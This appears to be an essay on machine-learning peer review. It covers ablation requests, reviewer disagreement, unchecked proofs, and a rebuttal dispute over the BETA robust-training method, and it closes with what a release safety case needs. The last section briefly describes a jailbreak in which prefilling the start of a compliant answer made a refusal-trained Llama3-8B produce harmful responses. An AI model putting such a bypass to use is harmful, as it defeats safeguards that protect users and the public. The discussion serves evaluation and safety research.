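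Reviewers often ask for ablations. *AblationBench* searched about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 for the letters "ablat". Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. That share overstates the demand, because a review may mention ablations only to praise them. A language model then picked out the reviews that suggested a specific new ablation. Those reviews covered 5,960 submissions, or about a quarter of the total.

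In a sample of 50 of those papers, the authors accepted the suggestion in 41 cases and added the ablation to their reply or a later version. Authors have a reason to agree with the reviewers scoring their work, so this doesn't show that all 41 papers needed the ablation. Researchers also differ over which ablations a method needs. When people proposed ablations for ten papers without seeing the experiments, their proposals had an F1 score of 0.65 against the ablations the authors had run, where 1 is a perfect match.

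In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted reviewers' criticisms into 17 types under seven themes. They developed the types from about 500 criticisms with the help of a language model. Three people who independently labelled another 100 mostly agreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three types concern experiments and three concern theory. The examples in the table are illustrations from robust training.

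| Type of criticism | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow experiments | A gain shown only on CIFAR-10 |
| Missing baselines or ablations | A new loss term, but no training run without it |
| Unreliable results | A half-point gain from a single seed |
| Missing theoretical justification | No argument for why the new loss should help |
| Unjustified assumptions | A convergence proof for convex losses, applied to a deep network |
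| Theory that doesn't match the experiments | A proof for smooth networks, followed by tests on ReLU networks |

Ma and colleagues summarise an exchange about a robust training method for models that learn without labels. The method adds two penalty terms, called SIR and AIR. A reviewer asked why it needed both, since AIR alone seemed to help on clean and attacked images. The authors replied that the two terms act on different parts of what the model learns, and cited experiments in which adding AIR had improved four existing methods. Those experiments support AIR but don't show what SIR adds. As a revision, Ma and colleagues suggest training with SIR alone, with AIR alone and with both.

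Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, looked at the reviews of 500 rejected ICLR papers. They report that 48% of the rejections were due to execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, 35% to a lack of novelty or significance, and 17% to both. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the rejections by what reviewers criticised, which may differ from what decided the outcome, because accepted papers also get requests for ablations and baselines. The figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that about a third of these papers needed a better idea rather than better evidence.

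There is also some evidence that reviewers' habits differ from the official criteria. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, gave a language model small samples of human reviews and had it write guidelines that imitated them. The model's guidelines emphasized missing ablations and incremental novelty, while the official ones put more weight on completeness, including sections on limitations and ethics. When other models scored papers by adding or subtracting points for each item in the model-written guidelines, their scores moved further from the human averages. So reviewers may often mention missing ablations without subtracting a fixed amount for them.

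### Disagreement and unchecked proofs

The same evidence can satisfy one group of reviewers and not another. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. The committees reached different decisions on about 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts.

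Individual reviewers' scores show similar disagreement. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on 1,000 papers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. The draw of reviewers may therefore explain why a paper's score stays low after a good reply, or why a paper is accepted, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

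Proofs get less scrutiny than their prominence in papers suggests. Żurawicki and colleagues found that about 43% of human reviews referred to a specific equation or formal result. The share may be higher for theoretical papers, since some of the papers probably had little mathematics to discuss. But mentioning an equation is much easier than checking a proof. ICML's form lets reviewers say they are "fairly confident" in their assessment without having carefully checked the mathematics, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a theory paper.

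One NeurIPS reviewer of *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) called it an important theoretical work on adversarial training but admitted not knowing enough to judge whether its proofs were correct. This gave the area chair a reason to rely on someone else for the proofs, but readers who see only the published paper don't know which parts anyone checked. The faulty descent argument for PGD training also went through peer review, and Latorre and colleagues published their counterexample five years later.

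### A dispute over guarantees and datasets

The public replies to the reviews of BETA, a robust training method that runs a separate attack for each wrong class, show how authors answer these requests. Robey and colleagues collected their side of the discussion in *A message to the AC* (area chair). It quotes the reviewers only in part, so the reviewers' case may have been stronger than it appears there.

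Two reviewers each gave the paper a 4, a borderline reject. The table gives their main requests and the replies.

| Request | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Explain how the theorem supports BETA when its searches are only approximate | No common adversarial training method has a guarantee for its searches |
| Test on SVHN, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet | Using only datasets like CIFAR-10 is standard practice |
| Test networks larger than a ResNet-18 | Earlier papers used similar networks, and there is no reason to expect a different result |
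| Report running times | Added: as an attack, BETA was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack |
| Tone down the claim that the usual loss is "fundamentally flawed" | Added an example in which that loss leads the attacker astray |
| Consider tasks other than classification | Outside the scope of the paper |

Both reviewers acknowledged that the replies addressed some of their concerns, but neither raised the score. Robey and colleagues then complained to the area chair that one reviewer was demanding an impossible guarantee and the other an unrealistic range of experiments.

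The complaint about the guarantee is only partly fair. In the passages quoted, the reviewer pointed out that BETA's theorem assumes an exact search, which a neural network doesn't allow, and asked Robey and colleagues either to prove that their method was always better than ordinary adversarial training or to give convincing experimental evidence. They answered that they had done both, and for the proof they pointed to one example in which cross-entropy misleads the attacker. That example shows that cross-entropy can fail, but not that BETA always, or even usually, does better.

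The example, a version of the one with the dog picture, also contained a mistake. The change meant to cause an error gave the correct class slightly more than half of the probability, so the network would still have answered correctly. The mistake is easy to fix, but arguments written for a reply are checked even less than those in the paper.

Robey and colleagues also overstated their case when they wrote that no algorithm could ever guarantee finding an adversarial example. Given enough time, a complete verifier will find one whenever it exists. But running the verifier on every image at every training step would be far too slow, so they are right in practice, and rejecting BETA for lacking this guarantee would mean rejecting PGD training as well.

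The reviewers had the better argument about datasets. Robey and colleagues claimed that BETA eliminates robust overfitting, but tested this only on CIFAR-10. They pointed out that well-known papers, including the one on TRADES, had used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. This has some force as an argument about fairness to authors, but it isn't evidence that the result holds on other datasets. Rice and colleagues had already observed robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so those were natural datasets to test.

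Tests on larger datasets would also have shown whether the method is practical. BETA needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Robey and colleagues agreed that this was a limitation and suggested a variant that learns from all the searches instead of keeping only the most successful one. The variant wastes less computation but doesn't reduce the number of searches.

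The request to go beyond classification was much weaker. The paper made no claims about other tasks, and adapting BETA to image segmentation, for example, would have been a different project. ICLR's guide discourages requests that would significantly change a paper's content.

Robey and colleagues argued that they had changed only the attacker's objective, so the old objective must cause robust overfitting. But BETA also runs nine searches per image, where PGD training usually runs one. Training with nine ordinary PGD searches per image, and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss, would have separated the effect of the objective from the effect of the extra searches. This may have been the most useful experiment, but neither reviewer, as quoted, asked for it. It needs no new dataset and about as much computation as BETA itself.

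ICLR published the paper, by Robey, Latorre, Pappas, Hassani and Cevher, in 2024. The dispute was probably about an earlier submission to another venue, because Robey and colleagues wrote that they couldn't upload a revised version, which ICLR allows during the discussion. The later acceptance doesn't prove the first reviewers wrong, because two committees often disagree about the same paper.

### Replies that settled the matter

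A specific request is easier to satisfy. When NeurIPS reviewed *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* in 2020, the reviewers criticized only the lack of a comparison with the best existing form of adversarial training. The authors supplied the comparison in their reply, and the area chair accepted it and strongly encouraged them to include it in the final version. The request addressed the claim that the method was an improvement, it was clear what would count as an answer, and the experiment was small enough to finish during the discussion.

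A paper can sometimes be accepted even if the authors' reply leaves some of the reviewers' questions unanswered. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (NeurIPS 2020) drew many questions, and the reply answered some of them, according to the meta-review. The area chair still valued the theory and the experiments, and encouraged the authors to address the remaining questions as best they could in the final version.

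Authors can also settle a dispute by changing the claim. According to notes from a reading group, Latorre and colleagues' paper on descent directions had a more provocative title before publication, which began with *Adversarial training descends without descent*. The published title keeps only the second half, about finding actual descent directions. It isn't clear whether a reviewer asked for the change. In the published abstract, Latorre and colleagues also acknowledge that PGD training still does better than their method on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation.

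### Which requests are worth making

Some reviewers ask for a guarantee because tests can't cover every attack. Their concern is justified, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had all passed peer review. But these reviewers need to say which guarantee they want, because requiring a certificate for each trained network would rule out PGD training, which remains one of the most useful methods available. A paper that claims a guarantee needs a proof, but strong attacks and a tuned baseline are the right evidence for a claim that a method does better than its baseline against such attacks.

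Others regard theorems as decoration when the experiments don't meet their assumptions. That is often fair, and reviewers may be partly responsible. If a method works but a reviewer complains that it lacks theoretical justification, the easiest response is to add a proof about a simpler problem. Still, a theorem with unmet assumptions can be worth having if it yields a prediction that experiments can test, as DDi's did. If removing the theorem would change none of the paper's predictions or design choices, reviewers shouldn't count it as evidence that the method is reliable.

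Whether requests for more experiments favour rich laboratories, as some complain, depends heavily on the kind of experiment. Vats and colleagues built a system that revises rejected and borderline papers and runs the missing experiments itself, for about $65 per paper. It resolved 128 of 150 criticisms of execution but only 2 of 18 criticisms of the idea. These figures may overstate its success because the system's own AI reviewer both guided and scored the revisions, though a separate AI reviewer also gave the revised papers higher scores. This suggests that many requests for ablations and baselines are now cheap to meet.

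However, Vats and colleagues chose only papers whose experiments fit on a single graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues needed about 4,760 hours on high-end processors to tune and verify four certified training methods for one dataset and one limit on pixel changes. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $9,500, and repeating the safety training of a large language model several times could cost far more. A reviewer who demands the same number of settings and seeds from every paper will exclude small groups from the areas that most need outside scrutiny.

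For such groups, the best answer is usually to narrow the claim. Evidence from one dataset is enough for a claim about that dataset, and both ICLR's and TMLR's criteria support this. But authors gain from claiming more, because a title that names a general achievement attracts more readers than one that names CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, and reviewers who score significance may reward it too. Reviewers should therefore hold the title and abstract to the same standard as the results section, since most readers read nothing else.

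ICML has a rule that would prevent many of these disputes. It tells reviewers to ask questions mainly when the answer would probably change their evaluation, and to explain how. For BETA, such a request might have read:

> Please train with cross-entropy and nine PGD searches per image. If robust overfitting remains in that run, I will accept that the new objective removes it and raise my score. If it disappears, please attribute the gain to the extra searches.

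Either outcome would have taught readers something, and the authors would have known in advance how useful the experiment would be. A request for "more datasets and larger models" sets no limit on the work and gives them no reason to expect that it will help.

### Evidence for a training or release decision

A developer deciding whether to continue training a model or release it needs a different kind of argument from the one in a conference paper. Reviewers can accept a narrow claim because it is true and interesting, but someone who approves a release has to ask whether the claims together cover the ways the system could cause harm. In aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions.

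Coalson and Hong's method for training refusals shows how much the two standards can differ. The six jailbreaks in the main tests had a low success rate, which supports a publishable claim about those jailbreaks. But the trained Llama3-8B model usually gave harmful responses when the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer. A company that runs the model on its own servers can stop users from doing that, and its safety case would need evidence that the block works. If the company releases the weights, anyone can supply those words, so the jailbreak results would do little to support the release.

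The burden of proof also differs. A reviewer who doubts a paper can recommend accepting it with a clear statement of its limits, and later work can correct the mistakes. In a safety case, an important unresolved doubt counts against the release, especially for open weights. Small doubts also add up. If the argument depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

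A safety case needs repeated attacks on the exact weights the developer plans to release. These should include attacks that have been known for years, because novelty matters a great deal to conferences but is irrelevant to a safety case. A safety case also needs people with the time and the incentive to find the weak claim in the argument, and a conference reviewer with several other papers to read rarely has both.
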